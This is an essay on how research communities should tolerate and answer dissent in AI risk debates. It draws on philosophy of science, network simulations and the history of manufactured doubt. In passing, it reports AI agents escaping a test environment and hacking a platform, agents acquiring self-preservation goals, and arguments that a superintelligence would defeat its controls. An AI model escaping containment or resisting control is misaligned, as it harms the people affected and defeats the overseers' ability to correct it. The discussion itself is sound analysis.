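# Dissenting Experts in AI Safety Debates: Whether to Tolerate Them and How to Answer Them

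## What dissent means here and who disagrees about AI risk

Scientific dissent is disagreement with a view that most of a scientific community accepts. Every field has dissenters, and their record is mixed. In 1982, when physicians blamed peptic ulcers on stress and diet, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall traced them to a bacterium, and the profession was slow to change its treatments. Ernst Mach, a leading physicist, said in 1897 that he did not believe in atoms. Their contemporaries had no sure way to tell which of them would turn out to be right.

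This old problem is extreme in artificial intelligence (AI) research. The field's leading figures disagree in public, sometimes with insults, about whether the systems they are building, or the successors of those systems, could kill everyone. Professional communities therefore have to decide how far to accommodate members and outside critics who contradict the prevailing view, and what rules to follow when arguing with them.

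Both questions became urgent in September 2026. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Then, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two days after the essay, President Trump responded with six social media posts dismissing the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax. Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'*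 reported the posts alongside falling stock prices and a planned meeting of the UN Security Council. People who wanted slower development had until then argued mostly against the heads of the labs, but now several of those heads agreed with them and the president opposed them.

### Dissent, consensus and expertise

Dissent here means open objection by a qualified person to the prevailing view in a given community. This excludes private doubts and objections from unqualified people. Consensus means a conclusion that most of the relevant experts accept, whether or not anyone has declared it. A signed statement can therefore report a consensus but not create one, and a government announcement to the contrary does not end it.

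An expert is someone whose training or work gives them better grounds for judging a particular question than a well-read outsider has, so a person can be an expert on one question and not on another. Coxon is an example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended him against attacks on his character but did not treat him as an expert on everything he said. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years. On other matters, Marcus wrote, Coxon was speculating or speaking outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* went further, arguing that most insiders who foresee extinction know very little about the fields from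 which they expect it to come.

That complaint is fair, and it applies to both sides. An extinction scenario may involve computer security, biology, military command and the economics of automation, and nobody has mastered all of these. A machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at zero has the same gaps as one who puts it at 50%. Nobody is an expert on the whole question, which is one reason why the number of experts on each side is weaker evidence here than it would be in, say, virology.

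### Four levels of tolerance

A community can grant a dissenter four things, the least of which is not punishing him. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is work on making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI that outdoes the best human minds) and was not clearly on track to have one. An employer meets the minimum by letting such a person keep his job, pay and projects.

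Giving dissenters a hearing is more demanding. Conference organisers who invite a well-known sceptic to address safety researchers give up an hour of the programme and may get complaints. A reasoned reply is more demanding still, because somebody has to understand the objection and answer that specific objection. The blogger Alexander did this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he answered the psychologist's four arguments in order.

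The most a community can grant dissenters is a change of view or practice, and it owes them this only when their objection succeeds. In his essay, Amodei moves towards the dissenters without conceding their original argument. He now favours slowing AI, but writes that it "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023. In his account, the models of 2023 were too weak to teach alignment researchers much, so extra time would not have helped, whereas current models are worth studying.

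In practice, the four things can also occur separately. A lab can protect an employee who objects without ever answering her objection. A writer can give a long answer to a critic he despises. A dissenter who has had a hearing and a good answer has no grounds to complain of intolerance just because nobody changed their mind.

### The same opinion in four communities

In the same post, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported this as startling news, but his immediate colleagues seem not to have been startled. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees were in general more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon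 Valley*). On the alignment team of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), the dissenter is therefore probably the person who thinks the danger is negligible.

It is less clear how widely the opinion is shared beyond such teams. These statements come from people who chose to speak up that week, and Marcus presumed that the thinking Coxon described was common in the labs but not universal. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger's number was his own and not Anthropic's, and he added that the risk from today's models is low.

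A university machine-learning department has no comparable house view. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Yann LeCun in New York, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind current AI, all made much of their careers in universities. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Surveys of AI researchers also show a wide spread of answers. A lecturer who repeated Hubinger's figure could expect some colleagues to agree and others to scoff, and whether she counted as a dissenter would depend on her department.

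On an AI safety forum, Amodei can instead sound complacent. His earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned of grave dangers but also cautioned against "doomerism", by which he meant, among other things, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was at his weakest when discussing people more worried than himself, and that some of his descriptions of them were plainly straw men. Amodei had written that pessimists tacitly assume an AI would pursue one narrow goal monomaniacally. In the LessWrong thread *on the adolescence of technology*, one commenter replied that this was a conclusion people had carefully argued for. The forum also has its own dissenters. Another commenter, who had just read a polemic by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the pessimists, had little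 sympathy for his complaints about straw men.

A White House official who agreed with Hubinger on the figure would be contradicting the president. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump put the fear of AI in the same class as the Russia investigation and climate change, and accused Amodei, whom the forum finds too mild, of taking part in the scare. This position is political, and it has never been a consensus in the sense defined above, because the people who hold it are mostly not experts on the question. It is also less uniform than the posts suggest. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes Trump as adding, on the same day, that "we have to be a little bit careful". Later that month he and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Amodei (2026) observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommended steps similar to his own proposal of outside evaluators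 working inside the labs.

### Three disputes under one name

People who argue about "AI risk" are often arguing about different things. One dispute is about how fast AI capabilities are growing and how far present methods can carry them. Amodei holds that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon.

A separate dispute concerns the likelihood of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, once very capable systems exist. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took the pessimistic side when he told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that if humanity builds superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Because his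 claim doesn't include a date, someone could accept it and still expect superintelligence in 2090.

Headline probabilities of extinction combine how soon superintelligence will arrive with how dangerous it would be. If we ignore disasters that weaker systems might cause, the chance of extinction within ten years is the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A researcher who puts these at 20 percent and 50 percent gets 10 percent, and so does a colleague who puts them at 80 percent and 12.5 percent. They would give the same answer in a survey, although she thinks superintelligence is probably more than ten years away but very dangerous, and he thinks it will probably arrive sooner and be fairly manageable. Evidence that progress had stalled should lower both their estimates, as should proof of a reliable method of control, but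 they would disagree about which of the two to expect.

Amodei and LeCun largely agree on the facts of the attack on Hugging Face but disagree about how likely AI risks are. Amodei interprets the attack as the work of a "fanatically devoted collective" that went after targets nobody had set it. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed enclosures, and that such incidents are wholly preventable. They dispute whether the cause of the attack would grow more dangerous as AI becomes more capable or would disappear with competent engineering.

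The remaining dispute is about which harms deserve attention, money and law first. TVW reported that some sceptics say talk of doomsday distracts from the immediate effects of AI and could produce rules that favour large companies over small ones. Measuring AI capabilities cannot settle this dispute over priorities, because two people may agree on every probability and still disagree about how to weigh a present injustice against a possible future disaster.

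### Who holds which position

Warners hold that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. They share the concern that developers are approaching systems more capable than people without a dependable way to control them. Hinton worries in particular about a model that surpasses human intelligence and becomes autonomous, according to TPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Bengio has warned about AI agents that acquire their own goals, such as self-preservation. Hubinger is concerned that there is no plan. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, take the most extreme position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods grow systems whose aims nobody chose or can inspect, so the builders of a superintelligence should expect to lose to it.

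People who warn about AI risk disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. Amodei, whose company builds the technology, wants to slow down. But in his November follow-up he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states might develop the technology first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely.

Sceptics doubt the claimed catastrophic risk, the claimed pace of capability, or both. LeCun doubts both, and the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* sets out his reasons. He doubts the pace because he thinks today's language models lack common sense and any grasp of the real world, so enlarging them will not produce human-level intelligence. He doubts the risk because he thinks the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution that does not come with intelligence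 alone. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear.

Marcus rejects extinction by 2030, but he thinks that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Pinker disputes the idea of intelligence that he thinks the scenarios assume. In the passage that Alexander quotes, he argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so intelligence is not a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards without limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and can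 keep control of them while they do.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender put present harms first. Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models that she had written with Bender, a linguist, and others. Critics in this camp argue that biased systems, exploited workers, mass surveillance and the power of a few companies are harming people now, and that speculation about a future superintelligence distracts from those responsible. They are dissenters both at a frontier lab and on a safety forum, but they disagree at least as strongly with people who want to accelerate AI development.

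The opponents of any slowdown include Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Opponents argue that AI promises large gains in medicine, productivity and living standards, and that restraint would delay these gains and might let China overtake the United States. TPR describes Huang as a leading voice for light regulation; his company also sells chips to most of the firms that a slowdown would restrain. Basu reports that Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Even if Sacks is right about the motives of those raising the alarm, their estimate of the risk could still be correct.

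## Why a research field can gain from members who disagree

An opinion that nearly everyone rejects may still be true, and John Stuart Mill built the best-known defence of dissent on this possibility. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he considers in turn what people lose by silencing a true opinion, a false one and a partly true one.

### Mill's reasons for hearing contrary opinion

People who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct an error, and they can't rule out that loss because nobody is infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Mill held that only critical discussion can assure people that even their true beliefs are justified. He was writing a political essay, but he meant this to cover every kind of knowledge. He thought Newton's physics, for example, deserved confidence because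 anyone was free to challenge it. Physicists later challenged it successfully, which strengthens his point.

Mill argues that false opinions are also worth hearing, because people who never have to answer objections forget the reasons for what they believe. Their view may be correct, but they hold it as a prejudice and will defend it badly against a serious opponent. He adds that people should hear objections from someone who believes them, since a teacher summarising the other side tends to leave out whatever makes it persuasive. By this standard, a safety team should hear LeCun's position from him or someone who shares it, not only from its own members' summaries.

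Mill thought that, most often, rival opinions each contain part of the truth. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that organisations will take decades to adopt AI widely, but wrong that people will keep control of it throughout. Someone who warns of AI's dangers and dismissed them altogether would miss the part they had right.

Mill expected the number of settled questions to grow as knowledge improved. He thought this necessary, though he regretted that a settled truth loses the benefit of live opponents. He was writing against laws and public pressure that silence people, whereas a conference that rejects a sceptic's paper leaves her free to publish it elsewhere. A research field also has to ration attention, money and laboratory time. Mill gives it good reasons to hear some dissent, but he does not say how much to hear or what counts as a proper hearing.

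### What makes criticism effective

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, bases her answer to the question about a proper hearing on the claim that data alone never single out one theory. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of a hormone whose presence correlates with some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Someone who thinks the hormone may be a by-product will not draw that conclusion from the same measurements. Researchers seldom state such assumptions because they take them for granted, and it usually takes a critic who does not share them to expose them.

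Amodei and LeCun disagree about the attack on Hugging Face because of assumptions like these. More detail about the attack might help, but only if each man states his assumptions and what evidence would count against them.

Longino holds that criticism can change minds for good reasons only in a community that meets four conditions. The community must have recognised venues where critics can publish or speak. It must take criticism seriously enough that beliefs can change in response, which she calls uptake. Critics and defenders must share some public standards, such as aims, methods and ethical rules, for judging whether an objection is relevant. Finally, members must have equal intellectual authority, adjusted for differences in what they know, so that nobody secures agreement through wealth, rank or the exclusion of opponents.

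AI research meets these conditions unevenly. It has plenty of venues, but warners often write on forums and company blogs, academic critics write for conferences, and lab employees write internal documents that outsiders cannot read, so an objection may never reach the people it concerns. Shared standards are a harder problem, because many warners accept arguments about how any sufficiently capable system with goals would behave, while many sceptics want to see the behaviour in an existing system before they take it seriously. Unless they first argue about which kind of evidence should count, each side will think the other has offered none. Longino's account allows for that argument because it leaves the standards open to criticism.

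Equal authority is hard to achieve when a few companies own the systems under study. The head of a frontier lab can get a hearing from presidents and the UN Security Council, and his staff have experience with unreleased models that no university critic can match. That experience is a good reason to believe him about what those models do, but neither it nor his access to presidents gives him special authority on how fast hospitals will adopt them.

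A community can meet all four conditions and still miss an error that every member makes. Longino points out that nobody criticizes an assumption that everyone shares, and that it may even grow stronger by surviving every internal debate. If every member of a safety team expects superintelligence within ten years, the team can argue fiercely about methods without anyone questioning the date. A department where nobody takes extinction seriously has the same problem. Longino's remedy is openness to critics from outside the community, although she concedes that suitable critics may be out of reach or may not exist yet.

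She asks only that members of a community acknowledge they might be wrong and withdraw any excess confidence when an outsider shows that one of their assumptions lacks firm support. They can keep the assumption unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other commitments. Meeting this moderate demand would greatly improve a dispute where people quote probabilities of extinction close to 0 or 100 percent.

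Longino is also open to pluralism, the idea that a complex process may have several correct accounts that do not fit together into one. In *The Third Way*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2002) called her positive account interesting and fruitful but found the version of pluralism she favours unclear and unmotivated. The debate over AI risk does not need pluralism, because two people who give opposite answers about whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe cannot both be right. Longino's four conditions are still useful, since people need effective criticism to find a single correct answer as much as to find several.

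### Dividing effort among rival theories

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, objects to treating agreement as the goal. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argues that dissent is the normal state of science and that a field can make progress without resolving it. She judges a field by how its researchers are divided among competing theories. A theory should keep followers only if it has some empirical success of its own, and theories with more success should attract more support. Other influences on researchers, such as pride, ideology or loyalty to a teacher, should favor each theory about equally. Consensus is appropriate only when a single theory has all the empirical successes.

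By that test, neither side of the AI dispute deserves the whole field's support. Warners can cite the attack on Hugging Face, having long predicted that AI agents would pursue aims nobody gave them, and sceptics can cite decades of overconfident predictions about machine intelligence. How to apply the test to extinction is less clear. Extinction would be unprecedented, so theories about it have no record of success or failure, and people must judge them by their predictions about lesser events.

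Kitcher made a related argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that applies even when everybody agrees which theory is the most promising. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 researchers are working on a problem and that approach A has a 70 percent chance of solving it if all of them pursue it. With 80 researchers, A would still have a 68 percent chance. Approach B is worse, but would have a 25 percent chance with the other 20. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, splitting the researchers this way leaves a 24 percent chance that both fail (0.32 × 0.75). The field then has a 76 percent chance of solving the problem, up from 70, even though every researcher correctly believes that A is the better approach.

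If 100 researchers each want to work on the approach most likely to succeed, they will all choose A. Kitcher's solution relies on a less noble motive, the wish for credit. If those who solve the problem share one prize, each of the 100 people on A can expect 0.7 percent of it, so someone who would have a 2 percent chance working alone on B would gain by moving. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that Kitcher and Michael Strevens both argued in this way that this motive may be good for science. But people won't necessarily stop moving when the division is best. In the example, 20 people on B could each expect 1.25 percent of the prize, against 0.85 percent for each person on A, so more would follow.

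This incentive is probably weaker inside an AI company than in a university. An employee who pursues an approach that her employer has rejected may lose access to computers and unreleased models, and may be unable to publish if it succeeds. Dividing the work is just as worthwhile there, but the people in charge have to arrange it.

### Zollman's model of a field that learns from its own results

Kitcher assumes that researchers know how promising each approach is. In practice they find this out by using the approach, and if nobody uses it, nobody finds out. This happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, saw no bacteria, and concluded that none could live in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. According to Wu and O'Connor, his study persuaded the research community, which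 settled on the theory that acid caused ulcers until Warren and Marshall overturned it.

Zollman (2007) used a computer model to study how such mistakes spread. He took it from economics, where it represents gamblers at slot machines with unknown odds. In Zollman's version, the gamblers are scientists, the machines are two methods, and a win is a successful application. One method is slightly better, but the scientists do not know which. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes both this model and his more elaborate 2010 version, which works as follows.

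1. Each researcher starts with a belief about how often a method succeeds, in the form of a beta distribution.
2. She uses the method that she expects to do best and never tries the other out of curiosity.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours, meaning the researchers with whom she communicates.
4. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and the next round begins.

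A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is a curve showing how a person spreads her confidence over all success rates from 0 to 1. We can think of α and β as the numbers of successes and failures she has already seen. She expects a success rate of α/(α + β), and her belief is firmer when α and β are larger. After seeing s successes in n new trials, she updates to Beta(α + s, β + n − s).

Suppose an old method is known to succeed half the time, and a new one actually succeeds 51 percent of the time. Anna starts with a belief of Beta(3, 2) about the new method, so she expects it to succeed 60 percent of the time. She tries it 10 times and gets 3 successes. Her belief moves to Beta(6, 9), her expectation falls to 40 percent, and she returns to the old method. Ben also expects 60 percent, but he starts at Beta(30, 20), which is a firmer belief. The same results move him to Beta(33, 27), an expectation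 of 55 percent, so he keeps testing the new method.

Anna has made no error in reasoning. Bad luck like this is common, since a method with a 51 percent success rate will produce 3 or fewer successes in 10 trials about 16 percent of the time. She would also have quit after four successes, so she had roughly a 35 percent chance of abandoning the better method after one batch. Ben's expectation would have stayed at 0.50 even if all ten trials had failed.

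Now imagine a field of ten researchers who all start where Anna did and who all see one another's results. Anna happens to report first. All ten move to 0.40, and all ten use the old method from then on. Nobody produces any further data about the new one, so nobody has a reason to reconsider, and the inquiry ends after ten trials with the wrong answer. (In the simulations all the researchers act at once, so the bad luck has to show in their combined results, but they get stuck in the same way.)

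If the ten instead form a ring, where each hears from only two others, Anna's result reaches two people. She and those two give up, and the other seven carry on at 0.60. Results from the seven may eventually win back the other three. If all ten were like Ben, they would all keep testing even if everyone saw Anna's result.

When the new method is bad, a researcher who firmly believes in it takes longer to recognize this. Suppose it succeeds only 40 percent of the time and the results match this rate exactly. The table shows how many trials a researcher must see before she stops expecting the new method to beat the old one. The last row describes someone so stubborn that in practice she never changes her mind.

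| Starting belief | Expected success at the start | After 3 successes in 10 | Trials needed to give up a bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Beta(30, 20) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 50 |
| Beta(30,000, 20,000) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50,000 |

A researcher who needs 50 trials to be persuaded protects the field against bad luck, but one who needs 50,000 mostly wastes its resources. Wu and O'Connor cite work by Holman and Bruner in which permanently biased members may prevent a group from ever agreeing. When simulated researchers start with very strong beliefs, they need a lot of evidence to change their minds, so the field does best when everyone sees everyone's results. Those who hear from only two colleagues often fail to agree within 10,000 rounds.

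The model therefore supports transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. This is a narrower conclusion than Solomon's. A field gains from dissenters who keep an alternative alive through a run of unlucky results, but only until the evidence against that alternative is strong. After that, the dissenters may keep speaking, as Mill would insist, but there is no longer a case for funding their experiments.

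### How robust the result is

Zollman concluded from his simulations that a community can be more likely to reach the right answer when its members know less about one another's results. He also found that these sparsely connected communities take longer to reach it. Other philosophers cited the work as a reason to think that too much communication might harm science.

Rosenstock and colleagues tested whether this holds more widely. In the original simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the better method's success rate up to 70 percent, the number of researchers from 4 to 100, and the number of trials each researcher runs per round. At each setting, they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared a ring network with a fully connected one.

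The ring's advantage disappeared over most of this range. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, it was less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and zero from 52.5 percent upwards. The advantage was larger when researchers collected data in small batches, since small samples are more often misleading, and it shrank as the field grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in every run, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

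They found a similar pattern in a different model, by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which each researcher sometimes explores by trying the method she thinks is worse. The ring did better when researchers explored 5 percent of the time, and the fully connected network did better when they explored 35 percent of the time. Both differences shrank as the better method became easier to recognise.

Limiting communication thus helps only when the question is hard, with few researchers, little data and rival theories that give similar results. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are highly simplified and that nobody has a good sense of which real communities correspond to which settings, so we can't assume that AI safety fits this description. They also think there are better remedies for a hard question than hiding good data. Researchers can keep investigating both theories even when one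 looks less promising, or the field can require more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory. Transient diversity was necessary in all the models they discussed, so the case for some dissent is much stronger than the case for less communication.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether less connected groups solve problems better. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd, in which teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier steps. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to discover the most advanced ones. Less connected teams were much more likely to succeed, because small groups explored different paths and then combined their findings. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

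### Ways to keep alternatives alive

Wu and O'Connor reviewed the methods of maintaining diversity found in such models and asked which of them a real field should use. They reject a general reduction in communication because it would slow work on easy questions for little benefit, could leave a field permanently divided, and would go against the norm that scientists share their findings. They allow temporary exceptions. The four teams that made images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately and compared results only at the end, so that one team's mistake could not influence the others. AI researchers could do the same when they assess whether a model is dangerous, with almost no drawback.

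They also advise against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A mild confirmation bias improves the performance of simulated groups, but a strong one divides them into camps that never agree. Stubborn scientists may also damage public trust by opposing a sound consensus. Both traits are common enough without encouragement, including in the debate about AI.

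They instead recommend that funders coordinate research. A funder can give most of its money to the leading approach and reserve a small part for less promising ones, so that the alternatives survive without anyone having to be irrational. Researchers who take on unpopular work accept a greater risk of finding nothing, and Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating them for it. Where experts disagree about which projects are promising, a funder could reject clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept exceptional ones, and draw lots among the rest. Coordinating research this way is easier in a field that depends on a few large funders than in one with many small ones.

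Another recommendation is to promote the work of researchers whose colleagues tend to ignore them. In a model by Wu, a dominant group disregards the results of a marginalised group, and the marginalised group becomes more accurate because it learns from everybody. The sensible response is to get the dominant group to listen, not to preserve the injustice for its benefits. Wu and O'Connor also favour a more demographically diverse research community, partly because people with different backgrounds may think of hypotheses that others would not have tried.

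Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share their research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to pay for it. Of their proposals, this is the most directly relevant to AI. In another of Wu's models, a small group reads everyone else's results but withholds its own. That group reaches the truth more often, while the rest of the field may settle on the worse theory because it lacks the group's data. A frontier lab that reads every academic paper and keeps its own failures secret is in much the same position as that group. A sharing rule for AI would need exceptions, because a detailed account of how a model can break into computers may help criminals more than it helps critics. A lab's evidence that a safety method failed is usually less dangerous to publish and more useful to people outside.

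All these models assume a single standard of success, so two researchers with the same evidence would agree about which approach is better. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, dropped that assumption. In their simulation, an approach is a series of design choices. Researchers improve their own approach one choice at a time and learn from others, but they may score the same approach differently because they have different aims. The simulated researchers did best when they constantly shared every approach they had explored, including those they thought worthless, since an approach that is useless to one researcher may be what another needs. Under certain conditions, a moderately diverse group ended up more satisfied than a uniform one.

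Michelini and Osorio measure success by how well each researcher's approach meets her own standards, so their result does not help with factual questions such as the probability of extinction. It applies better to the dispute about priorities. Researchers who study biased decisions by today's systems and those who study how to control future systems have different aims, but they may need the same tools for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. If one group discards a tool without reporting it, the other may have to reinvent it.

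### What carries over to AI risk

Much of the research on AI safety resembles Zollman's model. A team can test a method for detecting deception in an AI system, count how often it works, and try again the next day. If the method fails, the team loses some time and money. The argument for pursuing several approaches at once applies almost unchanged to this kind of work. But dissenters in Zollman's model benefit the field by running experiments, not by voicing their disagreement. A lab that lets a sceptic give talks but assigns her to the prevailing research programme gets the benefits of debate that Mill describes without the experiments that Zollman's model depends on. Outside critics cannot run those experiments either when they lack access to the systems they disagree about.

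The slot machine analogy fails when one bad trial could end the series. Suppose each trial of a method for controlling very capable systems carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A field that needed 100 trials to find out whether the method works would have only a 37 percent chance of completing them. A lab that tests whether it can control a superintelligence also puts everyone at risk, while a gambler loses only his own money. Wu and O'Connor accept a similar limit for other sciences, saying that diversity of practice is not always worth promoting when the tests do serious harm, as with nuclear explosions. A person can therefore support a dissenter's right to argue that a dangerous system is safe, and fund her research on weaker ones, without letting her run the dangerous system to test her claim.

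Experts also disagree about whether weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones. The model assumes that a method's success rate stays the same, so researchers can use early trials to predict later ones. LeCun's confidence in competent engineering implies something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would defeat controls that had worked on every earlier system. If so, a long run of successes would be poor evidence about the one trial that matters. Neither side can use the model to settle this without first showing that the model applies.

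The other difference is time. Every method that makes the simulated communities more accurate also tends to make them slower. The rounds have no fixed length, but if each took a week, the fully connected field of 100 researchers would agree in under five months and the ring in about 38 years. Many questions in science could wait that long, but if Amodei is right about the recent pace of progress, companies and governments will have to make decisions about AI long before any such process finishes. Delay would leave dangerous systems without safeguards if the warners are right, and would prolong restraint that postpones medical and economic benefits if the sceptics are.

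Decision theorists have studied how one person should balance learning against acting. A simple strategy that does well is to usually use the method that looks best and occasionally try the others, but less often as evidence accumulates. A research field can do the same by dividing the work among its members. It can act before they all agree and let dissenters continue their research afterwards. For example, a lab could postpone a release on the advice of researchers who warn of risks, and still pay sceptics to run experiments that might show the delay is unnecessary.

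## How to tell useful dissent from harmful dissent

Funders of unpopular research usually hope to learn something from it, but tobacco companies funded research questioning the dangers of smoking to create doubt. From the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, scientists and advocates they paid denied that smoking causes lung cancer and that secondhand smoke is harmful. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the campaign and calls the practice manufacturing doubt. The companies did not have to win the argument, because as long as it looked unsettled, governments had a reason to postpone regulation and smokers had a reason to keep smoking.

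### What manufactured doubt costs

The same practice has taken up climate scientists' time and sometimes put their safety at risk. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe a graph that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in the late 1990s. It showed northern-hemisphere temperatures rising steeply in the 20th century and became known as the "hockey stick" because of its shape. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, wrote two papers disputing it. According to Biddle and Leuschner, one paper used an incorrect version of the data, and the other discarded a genuine warming pattern as if it were noise.

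Climate scientists quickly rejected both papers, but politicians kept using them. A US senator cited the first against a climate bill in 2003. Two years later Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann demanding that he disclose his funding sources, his computer code and a history of his research. Barton had no power to compel an answer, but Mann felt threatened, took legal advice and called the episode "a major time sink". A National Academy of Sciences review supported the graph, but Barton still held hearings about it.

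Biddle and Leuschner think such attacks also frighten scientists who are not their targets. One researcher told Oreskes and Conway that colleagues on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoided strong claims because they feared being attacked, and several studies have found that the panel underestimated carbon emissions and sea level rise. Fear may not fully explain this, since scientists have long worried more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the effect needs further study.

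Biddle and Leuschner do not think a bad motive explains what makes dissent harmful. They do agree, as most people will, that something was wrong when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to regulation, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted an IPCC report. But scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a selfish wish for credit can help a field, as Kitcher argued. Someone who cared only about money and not at all about the truth would probably do damage. However, many climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and an outsider can rarely prove what drives a scientist.

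### Inductive risk

Their alternative starts from inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Suppose regulators must decide whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, is harmful. They can find it harmful or harmless, and either finding can be right or wrong.

| | The chemical is harmful | The chemical is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators conclude that it is harmful** | Correct | False positive: manufacturers lose a safe product |
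| **Regulators conclude that it is harmless** | False negative: the public stays exposed | Correct |

More cautious regulators make fewer false negatives but more false positives. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we should demand therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be. We should want strong evidence before accepting that a drug has no serious side effects, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

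Let p be the probability that the chemical is harmful, F the loss from a false positive and M the loss from a false negative. Treating the chemical as harmless leads to an average loss of pM, and treating it as harmful leads to an average loss of (1 − p)F. Caution therefore has the lower average loss whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). This threshold is 50 percent if both mistakes are equally bad and 5 percent if a false negative is 19 times worse. Two regulators who both put the probability at 20 percent can reach opposite decisions without either misreading the evidence, because they weigh the two mistakes differently. The formula applies to decisions rather than beliefs, so a government can sensibly prepare for an AI catastrophe that it thinks will probably never happen.

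*Inductive Risk* describes a limited reading of the argument before defending a stronger one. On the limited reading, the argument matters mainly when a claim has foreseeable practical consequences and suspending judgement is undesirable. Decisions about AI are like this, since a government that waits for better evidence has in effect chosen to let development continue.

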